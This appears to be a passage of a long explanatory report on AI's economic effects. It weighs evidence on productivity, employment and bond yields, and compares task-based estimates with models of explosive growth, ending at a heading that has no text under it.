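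Any effect of AI on productivity should be easier to see in the industries where AI can do most of the work. Soto and colleagues compared three groups of industries with different levels of exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services, but that group's lead is not new, and the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady. A gap that widened after 2022 would be much stronger evidence that AI is raising productivity.

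Other economists think the effect is already visible. Erik Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that a productivity "liftoff" had begun after growth doubled in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Imas had written that the gains seen in experiments had not reached the national figures, but he changed his mind in March, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, after a large upward revision to those figures. Furman, whose view is in between, believes AI has started to raise productivity a little, with signs visible "if you squint".

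An AI effect of the expected size is very hard to pick out in the productivity data, and a few good quarters or one big revision can't settle whether it is there. Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues predicted that AI would raise output per worker by 1.4 percent over three years, or a bit less than half a point a year. In November the bureau estimated in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that productivity had grown 2.1 percent over the past year. It later revised that figure to 2.4 percent, and the 0.3-point change is more than half of what those executives expect AI to add in a year.

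### Why gains might arrive late

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain weak figures early in a technological change with what they call the productivity J-curve. To get much from a new technology, a firm has to retrain staff, rewrite software and redesign jobs. This work is an investment, but statisticians mostly don't count it as output. They do count the hours spent on it, so measured productivity dips. Later the reorganisation raises the firm's output, and measured productivity climbs steeply.

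Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million of services a year, and the firm moves five of them to reorganising its work around AI. It now sells $9.5 million of services for the same number of hours worked, so its measured productivity falls by 5 percent. If the five produced plans and software worth $0.5 million, its actual productivity did not change. When the reorganisation is finished, the five go back to serving clients, and the 100 employees together produce $11 million of services a year. Measured productivity rises by nearly 16 percent, but the true improvement on the original $10 million is 10 percent.

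The argument is plausible and fits what happened with electric motors and computers. But it is hard to disprove, because it can explain weak figures as a sign that firms are still investing and strong ones as a sign that the investment has paid off. National productivity also hasn't obviously dipped in recent years. Brynjolfsson says the economy is now moving into a "harvest phase", which would require many firms to have reorganised already. The median firm in Ramp's data spends about $16 a month per employee on AI, so it is doubtful that most firms in the data have done so. A better test would follow individual firms to see whether productivity at those that reorganised earliest fell at first and then overtook that of other firms.

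Bottlenecks are a simpler reason why gains on single tasks don't produce equally large gains across the national economy. A programmer who writes code faster may still have to wait for someone to review it. Executives may also overrate the benefits. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed American firms and found that measured gains were smaller than executives perceived.

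### Employment

The gap between AI revenue and AI's contribution to GDP can be widest when AI replaces workers, because a lab can earn a great deal from a firm that cuts staff and produces no more than before. There is little sign of such replacement in total employment, and little should be expected yet, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined sales equal about 0.3 percent of the world's wages. Even if every dollar spent on AI replaced four dollars of labour, those sales would replace only about 1.2 percent of paid work.

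Young workers in certain jobs may be the exception. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) found that after generative AI spread, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. If employment in the less exposed work grew by 5 percent, for example, that would mean an actual fall of about 9 percent. Older workers in the same occupations saw little effect. Wages in the exposed jobs rose, according to the summary in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). That would make sense if firms were hiring fewer beginners and relying more on experienced staff.

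Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found the same pattern in Denmark, but the decline was no greater at firms that had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing young workers directly, those firms should have cut back more. Something else may have reduced entry-level hiring in these occupations, such as the end of the technology industry's pandemic hiring boom or the rise in interest rates in 2022.

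The Danish result is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that a firm buys AI and stops hiring graduates. But AI could still reduce hiring at firms that don't use it. A design agency might hire fewer beginners because its clients now make their own drafts with a chatbot, and another firm might put off hiring because it expects to use AI next year.

Later studies haven't resolved the question. Karger and colleagues cite Davis (2026), who found that employment in industries highly exposed to AI has lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there have not fallen. They also cite Gimbel and colleagues (2025), who found that the overall mix of occupations has been broadly stable. A Brookings review, *Research on AI and the labor market*, found the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature.

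The newest evidence is a little more worrying. Hatzius reports that, outside manufacturing, employment is now growing more slowly and unemployment is higher in American industries where more firms use AI, and that both relationships are statistically significant. Kharazian, by contrast, found that firms adopting AI increased employment by 10 percent. Both findings could be true if adopters grow by taking business from rivals, which then cut more jobs than the adopters add. Neither finding shows that AI was the cause.

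Workers' share of output has also fallen to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. A shift in spending from wages to AI would lower this share, but AI sales are still too small to explain much of the decline, which began long before ChatGPT.

### Whether bond markets expect rapid growth

Interest rates can show what growth investors expect before it happens. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow and spend now, so lenders can charge higher real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using this to test whether markets expect transformative AI soon.

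In a simple model, the real interest rate is *r* = *ρ* + *γg*, where *g* is the expected yearly growth of consumption, *ρ* measures impatience, and *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If *γ* is 2 and investors come to expect growth of 10 percent a year instead of 2 percent, the real rate should rise by 16 percentage points. Fear of a catastrophe also raises the rate, by increasing *ρ*, because people who doubt they will be alive have little reason to save. High rates would therefore show that investors expected either much faster growth or a catastrophe.

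Chow and colleagues concluded from low real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. The premise that rates are low holds less well now. Long-term US real yields have reached their highest level in more than two decades, according to EconoTimes' *Brooks Warns Rising U.S. Real Yields Could Push Economy Toward Recession* (2026).

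But long-term interest rates have risen far too little to signal explosive growth. Hatzius estimates that they have risen about one percentage point across rich countries since early 2026. Even if higher expected growth explained the whole increase, the formula with *γ* at 2 would imply only half a percentage point of extra growth a year.

Expected growth probably doesn't explain all of the rise in real borrowing costs. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, attributes the rise to heavy bond sales by governments and AI companies. Hatzius also partly blames both, and estimates that higher rates will reduce GDP by a cumulative 0.6 percent if they last. The economist Robin Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, thinks government deficits matter more than AI borrowing. He points out that long-term yields hardly moved when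 AI shares fell sharply in early November. But yields had fallen during October's sell-off as frightened investors bought government bonds, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026). Because yields responded differently in the two sell-offs, neither is much of a test of Brooks's view.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines American bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The simple theory predicts that yields should rise if new models make investors expect faster growth. Yields instead fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Most of the fall came around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

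Taken literally, the simple model implies that the average release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or made investors think slightly less likely an extreme outcome such as a catastrophe or the end of scarcity. It would be odd for good news about AI to do either.

The finding is also somewhat fragile. It is statistically significant over 15 trading days on either side of a release, but not over 30 once Andrews and Farboodi correct for the number of bonds they tested. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell by about 0.1 points around releases of closed models and rose by about the same amount around releases of open-weight ones. With both kinds included, the cumulative effect was hard to distinguish from zero. But Andrews and Farboodi report results similar to their original ones when they add Meta and DeepSeek,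 which released open-weight models.

If yields do fall on good AI news, that need not mean investors are pessimistic about growth. Howard Kung, James Paron and a co-author argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth makes government debt safer because it raises tax revenue much more than spending. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 0.7 points. By that estimate, the fall they cite around model releases, 0.09 points over fifteen days, would correspond to only about 0.01 points of extra annual growth per release.

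In Caleb Maresca's model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year while the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. The gains go mainly to people who own shares, while those who depend on wages become more eager to hold safe bonds. If Maresca is right, low or falling rates don't show that investors doubt AI, and bond market data can't be used to settle the argument about growth.

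## Why task-by-task estimates predict small gains

Most economists who expect small gains from AI estimate them by adding up savings on individual tasks. The best-known estimate is from *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, by the MIT economist and Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu (2025). He calculated that AI would raise American total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. TFP is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

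Several later estimates use Acemoglu's formula with different inputs, and some are ten times as large as his. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two of them to show how much the results depend on the inputs.

### From one task to the whole economy

The formula is a version of Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. If a task accounts for a share *s* of GDP and its cost falls by a fraction *c*, the economy's productivity rises by about *s* × *c*. Suppose bookkeeping takes up 2 percent of GDP and AI makes it 10 percent cheaper. Firms can then do the same bookkeeping with less labour and equipment, saving 0.2 percent of GDP. The labour and equipment they save can produce something else, so productivity rises by about 0.2 percent.

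A 10 percent saving on bookkeeping frees the same resources as a 10 percent saving on any other task that costs the same, even though every firm needs bookkeeping and the economy would be in trouble if it stopped. The theorem assumes competitive markets and is accurate only for small changes.

Acemoglu's calculation has five steps:

1. **Exposed tasks.** Tasks that AI could largely do account for 19.9 percent of GDP. This figure relies on ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, who judged how much of each task in a database of American occupations a language model could perform.
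2. **Profitable tasks.** Firms will find it worthwhile to automate 23 percent of those tasks within ten years, so AI affects 0.199 × 0.23, or 4.6 percent of GDP.
3. **Labour savings.** AI cuts labour costs on these tasks by 27 percent, the average gain in two studies, one of professional writing and one of customer support.
4. **Total savings.** Labour makes up 57 percent of the cost of exposed tasks, and the rest doesn't get cheaper. Total costs fall by 0.27 × 0.57, or 15.4 percent.
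5. **Productivity.** The gain is 0.046 × 0.154, or 0.71 percent over ten years.

That result comes from Acemoglu's April 2024 draft, according to *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025). The published figure of 0.66 percent implies total savings of 14.4 percent instead of 15.4. Either way, AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

### Changing one input at a time

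In *AI and Growth* (2024), the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel kept the labour share at 57 percent but raised the other three inputs. The last column below shows how each change alone affects the draft's gain of about 0.7 percent.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% | 1.5% |
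| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| All three changes together | | | 6.8% |

No single change more than triples the gain, but together they multiply it by almost ten, to 0.68 percentage points a year. Exposure has the largest effect, and it is also the input for which Aghion and Bunel have the weakest evidence. Their 60 percent comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require, and AI can have an ability that a job requires but still be unable to do the job's tasks.

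They have a better case against the 23 percent. That figure comes from Svanberg and colleagues' study of computer vision (software that interprets images), which used the prices of the time. Using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI won't get cheaper over that period. If costs fell by 22 percent a year, as Aghion and Bunel assume, about half of exposed tasks would be worth automating within ten years. If they fell by 50 percent a year, about 80 percent would be. Zhang and colleagues found that the price of AI of a given quality has recently fallen by 71 percent a year. But the price of a model is only part of what a firm pays for automation, because the firm also has to adapt the model to its work.

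The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates that AI will raise productivity by 1.5 percent by 2035 (Arnon 2025, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*). Arnon keeps Acemoglu's 23 percent and starts from a similar labour saving, 25 percent, which rises to 40 percent over the coming decades. The main difference is that he counts 40 percent of GDP as exposed, double Acemoglu's share, though both use the same ratings.

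Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five groups, according to whether AI could do none of the work, up to 50 percent, 50 to 90 percent, 90 to 99 percent, or all of it, and scored the groups 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. According to Arnon, Acemoglu counted only tasks where AI could do more than half of the work, and he left out the middle group because he took its score of 0.5 to mean exactly half. Arnon includes that group and gives more weight to the 90 to 99 percent group. His reading fits the original definitions better, so Acemoglu's exposed share is probably too low even for the models of 2023.

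In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, changed the second and fourth steps. They replaced the profitable share with a forecast of the share of firms that will use AI in their core business by 2034. For the United States, the forecast ranges from 30 percent if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did to about 60 percent if it spreads like mobile phones. They also applied their 30 percent saving to all costs, because a worker who finishes sooner also frees up a desk and a computer. Acemoglu's saving on total costs is about half as large.

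AI could speed up 50 to 80 percent of tasks in finance or software. At the national adoption rates, productivity in those industries would rise 4.5 percent (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3) to 14.4 percent (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3) over the decade. Farming and construction would gain far less, because AI could speed up only 10 to 30 percent of their tasks.

| Estimate | Tasks exposed | Share of those affected | Saving | Added growth per year |
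|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% of labour costs | 0.07 points |
| Arnon | 40% | 23% | 25% of labour costs, rising to 40% | 0.15 points |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% of labour costs | 0.68 points |
| Filippucci and colleagues, US | 10–80%, depending on the industry | 30–60% | 30% of all costs | 0.4–1.3 points of output per hour |

The last row looks higher partly because it measures output per hour. Output per hour tends to rise about one and a half times as much as TFP because firms also invest in more equipment.

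Anthropic applied the same framework to records of how people use Claude and got 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, according to *AI Economics* (2026). People mostly use Claude for work it does well, so these records probably overstate the savings on other tasks.

### An experiment with better and worse models

Most of these estimates treat AI's savings as fixed, although the models keep improving. Merali (2025) measured how much difference better models make in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. He gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, such as evaluating vendor contracts or making slides. He randomly assigned each person to work alone or with one of 13 language models. Participants earned $15 for an acceptable answer and another $15 for a good one.

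People with AI earned 81 percent more per minute, excluding bonuses, and their grades rose from 3.3 to 3.9 out of 7. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8 percent. The reduction was 10.7 percent for analysis and writing but only 4.8 percent for tasks with several steps and outside tools, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The participants used a plain chatbot with few tools, so the experiment provides little evidence about today's agents.

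Merali then projected a productivity gain of about 20 percent over ten years. AI users start out 1.81 times as productive as people working without AI. After five more years of progress, each task takes them 66 percent as long, so they are 1.81/0.66, or 2.75 times as productive as people without AI, a gain of 175 percent. Merali uses this midpoint gain as the average for the decade and multiplies 0.199 × 1.75 × 0.57 to get 20 percent.

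Most of the distance between 0.7 and 20 percent comes from how Merali uses the formula. He drops the 23 percent, because running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wage. He also treats a 175 percent rise in productivity as a 175 percent saving, which is impossible. Someone who is 2.75 times as productive needs 36 percent of the time, a saving of 64 percent. With that saving the formula gives 7.2 percent, and with the 23 percent restored it gives 1.7 percent. (Acemoglu takes the same shortcut, but at 27 percent it does little harm, because the true saving is 21 percent.)

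The 8 percent yearly improvement may also be too high. Merali treated people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so part of the improvement may come from having any AI at all. Still, 7.2 percent would be ten times Acemoglu's estimate, and it is a reasonable reading of the experiment if nearly all exposed tasks will be worth automating.

The grades suggest that these estimates of savings could also be too low. On analysis and writing tasks, the best models scored above 6 when they worked alone, but people using them scored about 4.3, no higher than people using much weaker models. A firm that let the best models work unsupervised might therefore gain more than any study of assisted workers can measure.

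### What the formula leaves out

Updating the exposure ratings wouldn't be enough to produce an estimate of rapid growth. Critics of the low estimates often point out that the ratings date from 2023. Models have since moved from short pieces of text to software projects that would take a skilled person more than a day. But even if AI could help with every task in the economy, Acemoglu's other inputs would give a gain of only 3.5 percent over ten years. If every task were also worth automating, the gain would be about 15 percent. The formula can't give a gain above 57 percent, even if AI does all work for free, because labour is only 57 percent of costs.

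Hulten's theorem would have stopped being accurate before that point. As a task gets cheaper, firms do more of it, and the formula ignores the benefit of this extra use. The table shows the productivity gain when a task that makes up 10 percent of costs gets cheaper. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms switch to whatever has become cheaper.

| Fall in the task's cost | Hulten's formula | Elasticity 0: no extra use | Elasticity 1: same share of spending | Elasticity 2: larger share of spending |
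|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 5% | 5.3% | 7.2% | 10% |
| 90% | 9% | 9.9% | 26% | 90% |

This objection has little effect on Acemoglu's calculation, because the cost savings Acemoglu uses are about 15 percent and the formula works well at that size. It matters a great deal for anyone who expects AI to make whole categories of work almost free, because the gain would then depend on whether other tasks became bottlenecks.

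The formula also counts only what AI saves on work that people already do. In 1995, the same method would have counted the savings on stamps and phone calls that the internet replaced, but missed the value of search engines. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticises Acemoglu's choice of which effects to count. Acemoglu replies in part that some new uses of AI may have negative social value, as Cunningham notes. That is a fair point about welfare but a weaker one about GDP or revenue, since people pay for many things that do society no good. Arnon also leaves out new products and acknowledges this as a limitation.

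The most important omission is probably AI's effect on research. Cheaper bookkeeping raises productivity growth only until every firm has adopted it. Arnon's estimate follows this pattern, with AI's contribution peaking at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fading. If AI also helped people find new ideas, growth could stay higher. Aghion and Bunel therefore say their estimate may be a lower bound, but they consider the effect hard to quantify. Their example is GNoME, an AI system that proposes new materials, which scientists still have to test in a laboratory.

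The economist Jonathan Haskel and his co-authors have tried to include innovation in their estimates. According to a summary by MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, they expect AI to add as much as one percentage point a year to growth in American output per hour, and about 0.3 points in Europe. That is at the high end of the task-based estimates but far from explosive growth. But their method relies on recent trends in investment and software research, so it wouldn't capture AI that took over research.

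### Savings in the laboratory and at work

Economists who defend low estimates reply that experiments overstate AI's benefits. An experimenter picks a task with clear instructions and a result that is easy to grade, and nobody has to wait for a colleague's approval. In a trial by Peng and colleagues, programmers using GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant, completed one set assignment 56 percent faster. But in a study by Cui and colleagues, developers who used Copilot in their ordinary jobs completed 26 percent more tasks. Arnon lists both results and uses an average saving of 25 percent.

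Acemoglu also expects AI to save less on the tasks it takes on next. Early studies covered work that is easy for AI to learn because it has a clear measure of success. In harder work, such as diagnosing an unusual illness, the right decision depends on the situation, and the best answer may be unclear even afterwards. Allowing for smaller savings on such tasks lowers his estimate to 0.53 percent.

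The reply is sound, but it can't explain most of the disagreement. Halving Aghion and Bunel's savings because workplaces are messier than experiments would still leave a gain of 3.4 percent, five times Acemoglu's figure. The Copilot studies tested an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, and today's agents may lose more or less of their advantage in real offices than that assistant did.

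Acemoglu's estimate implies that AI will raise output per worker by about 1 percent over ten years, which is less than the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect over three years.

### Which estimates have changed

Acemoglu has not become more optimistic as models have improved. In June 2026, Fortune quoted him as saying that huge productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", which he doubts is near. In a July essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, he predicted that AI would fully replace less than 5 percent of work over the next ten years. That is close to the 4.6 percent of tasks in his 2024 calculation, which covered a ten-year period ending two years earlier.

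Aghion and Bunel have also kept their 2024 estimates, repeating them in a later article on the New Zealand site interest.co.nz. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes forecasts for the US Congress, is near the low end of the estimates. In February 2026 it assumed that AI would add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*.

The OECD economists have raised their estimates for the United States. In 2024, *Miracle or Myth?* estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. A spring 2025 review, *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025), gave a range of 0.3 to 0.7 points. In May 2026, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) raised the upper figure to 0.9 points. That is half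 as much again as the top estimate in 2024, but it would still mean ordinary growth.

### What the estimates imply for AI revenue

Firms won't keep paying more for AI than it saves or earns them, so a low estimate of the savings also limits AI revenue. If Acemoglu's 0.66 percent gain applied to the whole world's GDP of $120 trillion, firms would save about $800 billion a year by the end of his ten-year period. That is before paying for the AI, because his 27 percent figure comes from studies of how much work people get done, which don't subtract its price. The most firms could sensibly pay is therefore about $800 billion a year, well short of $2 trillion. Even that is a high estimate, because poorer countries have more manual work.

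The limit is higher if AI replaces workers outright. Wages for the tasks that Acemoglu expects AI to affect come to 2.6 percent of GDP (0.046 × 0.57), or about $3.1 trillion a year worldwide. Firms could use AI for those tasks, pay 73 percent of the old wages for it, and save the other 27 percent. AI revenue would then be about $2.3 trillion, with a productivity gain of only 0.7 percent. But AI companies would have to charge nearly three quarters of a human wage, and competition makes that unlikely. If they charged a quarter of the wage, revenue would be less than $800 billion.

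Aghion and Bunel's inputs imply a much larger gain of 6.8 percent, which would save firms about $8.2 trillion a year worldwide. AI companies could earn $2 trillion a year by keeping a quarter of that, even though growth would be only about 0.7 points a year higher. But if the savings build up evenly from mid-2024, they would reach only about $4.5 trillion a year by the end of 2029, and AI companies would have to keep 44 percent of them to earn $2 trillion.

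Some AI revenue falls outside these limits. Households buy AI for help and entertainment, which don't show up in any firm's costs, and companies can use AI to sell new products that the formula doesn't count. Firms may also spend more on AI than it saves them for a few years because they expect it to improve, and those years could be enough to affect a forecast that ends in 2030.

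## Whether automation could push growth above 10 percent a year

Task-by-task estimates leave out two feedback loops that could keep growth high for years. Machines that replace workers can help build more machines, and AI that does research can find ways to improve them. The American economy now grows about 2 percent a year. Economic models with these feedback loops can produce growth of 10 to 30 percent a year, which would double the economy about every three to seven years.

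Many people at AI companies expect AI to push growth to around 10 percent a year or more. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) collected some of their predictions in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* to argue against them. Amodei has said AI could raise growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas take to mean growth of 100 percent a year.

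### Workers that companies can build

A standard growth model has output *Y* = *A* × *K*^0.3 × *L*^0.7, where *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *L* is labour and *A* is productivity. If companies double their capital but keep the same number of workers, output rises by only 23 percent (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23). Doubling capital again costs twice as much and adds another 23 percent. Investment alone therefore can't keep growth high, because it can't increase the number of workers.

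If AI and robots could do everything that workers do, companies could build labour as well as capital, and doubling both would double output. The yearly growth rate would then be *s* × (*Y*/*K*) − *δ*, where *s* is the share of output invested, *Y*/*K* is the yearly output from each dollar of capital (including AI workers), and *δ* is the share of capital that wears out each year.

Replacing workers with machines leads to fast growth only if the machines are cheap. A dollar of capital in a rich country yields about 29 cents of output a year. With 20 percent of output going to investment and 5 percent of capital wearing out each year, the formula gives growth of less than 1 percent. If AI workers were so cheap that a dollar of capital yielded 75 cents, growth would be 10 percent. Chips wear out faster than buildings, so an economy that ran mostly on chips would need an even higher yield to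 grow that fast.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated what an AI worker might cost. They started from a guess at the human brain's computing power and found that hardware to match it would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that saved 20 percent of its output could grow by 30 percent a year without inventing anything new. But estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely. If an AI worker cost ten times as much, the economy would have to save all its output to grow that fast. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies and assumes that little of the hardware wears out. However, hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years. At that rate, an AI worker would become ten times cheaper in a little over eight years.

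Automated research adds the second feedback loop. New ideas get harder to find, and doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 25 percent (2^0.32), according to the estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu use. But if AI did both production and research, doubling all inputs would multiply output by about 2.5 (2^(1 + 0.32)). The larger economy could then double its inputs again in less time, so growth would keep accelerating.

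This acceleration requires the two exponents to add up to more than 1. When human workers limit production, capital is the only input companies can build more of, so the production exponent is only 0.3. Adding the research exponent of 0.32 gives 0.62, so doubling capital and research raises output by only 54 percent, and growth slows. If AI replaces workers, the production exponent could still be below 1 because land or other inputs can't be increased, but it would have to fall below 0.68 to stop the acceleration.

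Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at "about even" by the end of this century. They define explosive growth as world output at least 30 percent above its previous yearly peak. They considered regulation, shortages of land and energy, slow automation and unreliable AI, and judged each unlikely to prevent it. But if five independent obstacles each had a 15 percent chance of blocking explosive growth, the chance that none did would be only 44 percent. We can also infer very little about growth in 2030 from even odds by 2100.

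### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI built the GATE model to simulate how such an acceleration might unfold. *GATE* (2025) combines a model of how computing power improves AI, a model of how AI takes over tasks, and a growth model that determines how much the economy invests. In the model, more investment leads to more capable AI, which raises output and pays for further investment.

In the default simulation in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated only 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires AI to automate 50 to 70 percent of tasks. These figures surprised Potlogea and Ho, who had expected the remaining human work to limit growth more.

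Much of the speed comes from the amount of investment. GATE calculates that the world should have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about a quarter of its output. The five big American technology companies plan to spend about $755 billion in 2026, about 3 percent of that, and some of it isn't for AI. Such heavy spending is worthwhile in the model because full automation would let AI capture much of the world's $50 trillion in wages. In the default simulation, workers also change tasks without delay or cost, work that needs robots faces no separate obstacle, and businesses don't take years to adopt what AI can do.

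Potlogea and Ho don't believe GATE's default dates, under which the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, so they added three obstacles: AI developers who capture only part of the value they create, investors who are unsure how much AI can automate, and workers who can't move to other tasks. With these obstacles, growth was still 12 percent a year once AI had automated 40 percent of tasks. They also point out that GATE leaves out general productivity improvements, which would speed up growth.

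The investment figure is a good reason not to use GATE to predict dates. Either investors are missing an extraordinary opportunity or the model leaves out something they can see. Its estimate of how fast the economy would grow at a given level of automation may be more reliable, but that depends on how much the tasks still done by people limit growth in the rest of the economy.

### Bottlenecks, and where the freed workers go

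The strength of this limit depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If it is 0.5 and there are two groups of tasks, output is multiplied by 1 / (*a*/*x* + *b*/*z*), where *a* and *b* are the groups' original shares of costs, and *x* and *z* are the amounts of each group the economy now does, as multiples of the original amounts.

If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up half the economy, and people do as much of the other half as before, output only doubles, because 1 / (0 + 0.5) = 2. Similarly, if a two-hour trip consists of an hour on the motorway and an hour on country roads, a car that covered the motorway instantly would still need an hour for the rest.

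But automation frees the workers and capital that used to do the automated half. If they all move to the other half, those tasks get twice the labour and capital, and the factor becomes 1 / (0.5/2), or 4. Erdil and Besiroglu derive a general formula for output that includes this movement. The last column below shows its results at an elasticity of 0.5.

| Share of the economy that AI does almost for free | Output if nothing moves | Output if all freed workers and capital move |
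|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times as high | 1.2 times as high |
| 30% | 1.4 times as high | 2 times as high |
| 50% | 2 times as high | 4 times as high |
| 90% | 10 times as high | 100 times as high |

Annual growth depends on how long the change takes as well as on its size. If output rises fourfold over ten years, it grows by 15 percent a year, but if the same rise takes thirty years, it grows by less than 5 percent a year. Most of the gain also comes late. With full movement, automating the first tenth of the economy raises output by 23 percent, while going from 80 to 90 percent multiplies it by four. An economy could therefore automate tasks at a steady pace for years and see only moderate growth before output rises very rapidly.

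Movement helps explain GATE's results too. Its default elasticity is about 0.6. At that elasticity, automating 30 percent of labour's tasks almost for free multiplies what labour produces by about 2.5 if all the freed workers move, and by about 1.7 if none do. Spread over five years, that is growth of 20 percent a year in one case and 12 percent in the other. (Total output would grow less than this unless other capital kept up.)

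Neither column of the table is realistic for the next few years. An accountant can't become a nurse in a month, and a company can't quickly turn an office tower into a hospital. The result should be closer to the column without movement over a few years, and closer to the column with movement over several decades. Assuming unlimited productivity also overstates what AI can do, because it needs chips for every task. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

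### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use an even lower elasticity, 0.3. They call the tasks that hold back output "weak links". In their example, AI becomes infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy. GDP then rises by less than 20 percent if nothing else changes, or by almost 80 percent if all the freed workers and capital move to other tasks.

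Their main contribution is to fit a model of this kind to American history, using past automation to estimate how fast machines improve and take over new tasks. No record exists of which tasks machines have taken over and when, so they took what they call the "heroic" step of asking ChatGPT's research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and judge how automated each task was at various dates.

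They found that machines had been improving at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people had at theirs. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the economy would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth between then and 2023. Machines would still have improved, but only at tasks they already did. The result is sensitive to ChatGPT's answers, though. If the true rate of automation was half the rate in those answers, the lower bound on the machines' advantage falls to 0.1 points.

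Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future in two ways, letting automation speed up research in both.

| | Machines improve as they have across American business | All machines improve as fast as computers have |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' advantage over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2 percent | 4.2 percent |
| Later growth | 2.5 percent in 2075 | About 6 percent in 2030, nearly 10 percent in 2040 |
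| In the end | Depends on whether people must always do some tasks | Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some tasks |

The model no longer describes anything real once it predicts infinite income. Its useful result is that growth rises slowly at first, taking until about 2040 to reach 10 percent even if the whole economy improves like the computer industry. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth at twice the actual rate, so the real economy has already fallen behind it.

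The research feedback is weak at first, as the gains in production are, because the tasks that people still do limit total output. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones calls such limiting tasks weak links, and he argues that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of them.

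*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, accepts much of this reasoning but expects annual growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest case it cites from the paper. The post attributes the gap mainly to automation arriving earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. That is a reasonable objection to using history as a guide, because no earlier machine could learn many kinds of office work at once. But the post's prediction also requires machines to take over physical work quickly, and rapid progress in coding and mathematics is weaker evidence for that.

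### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

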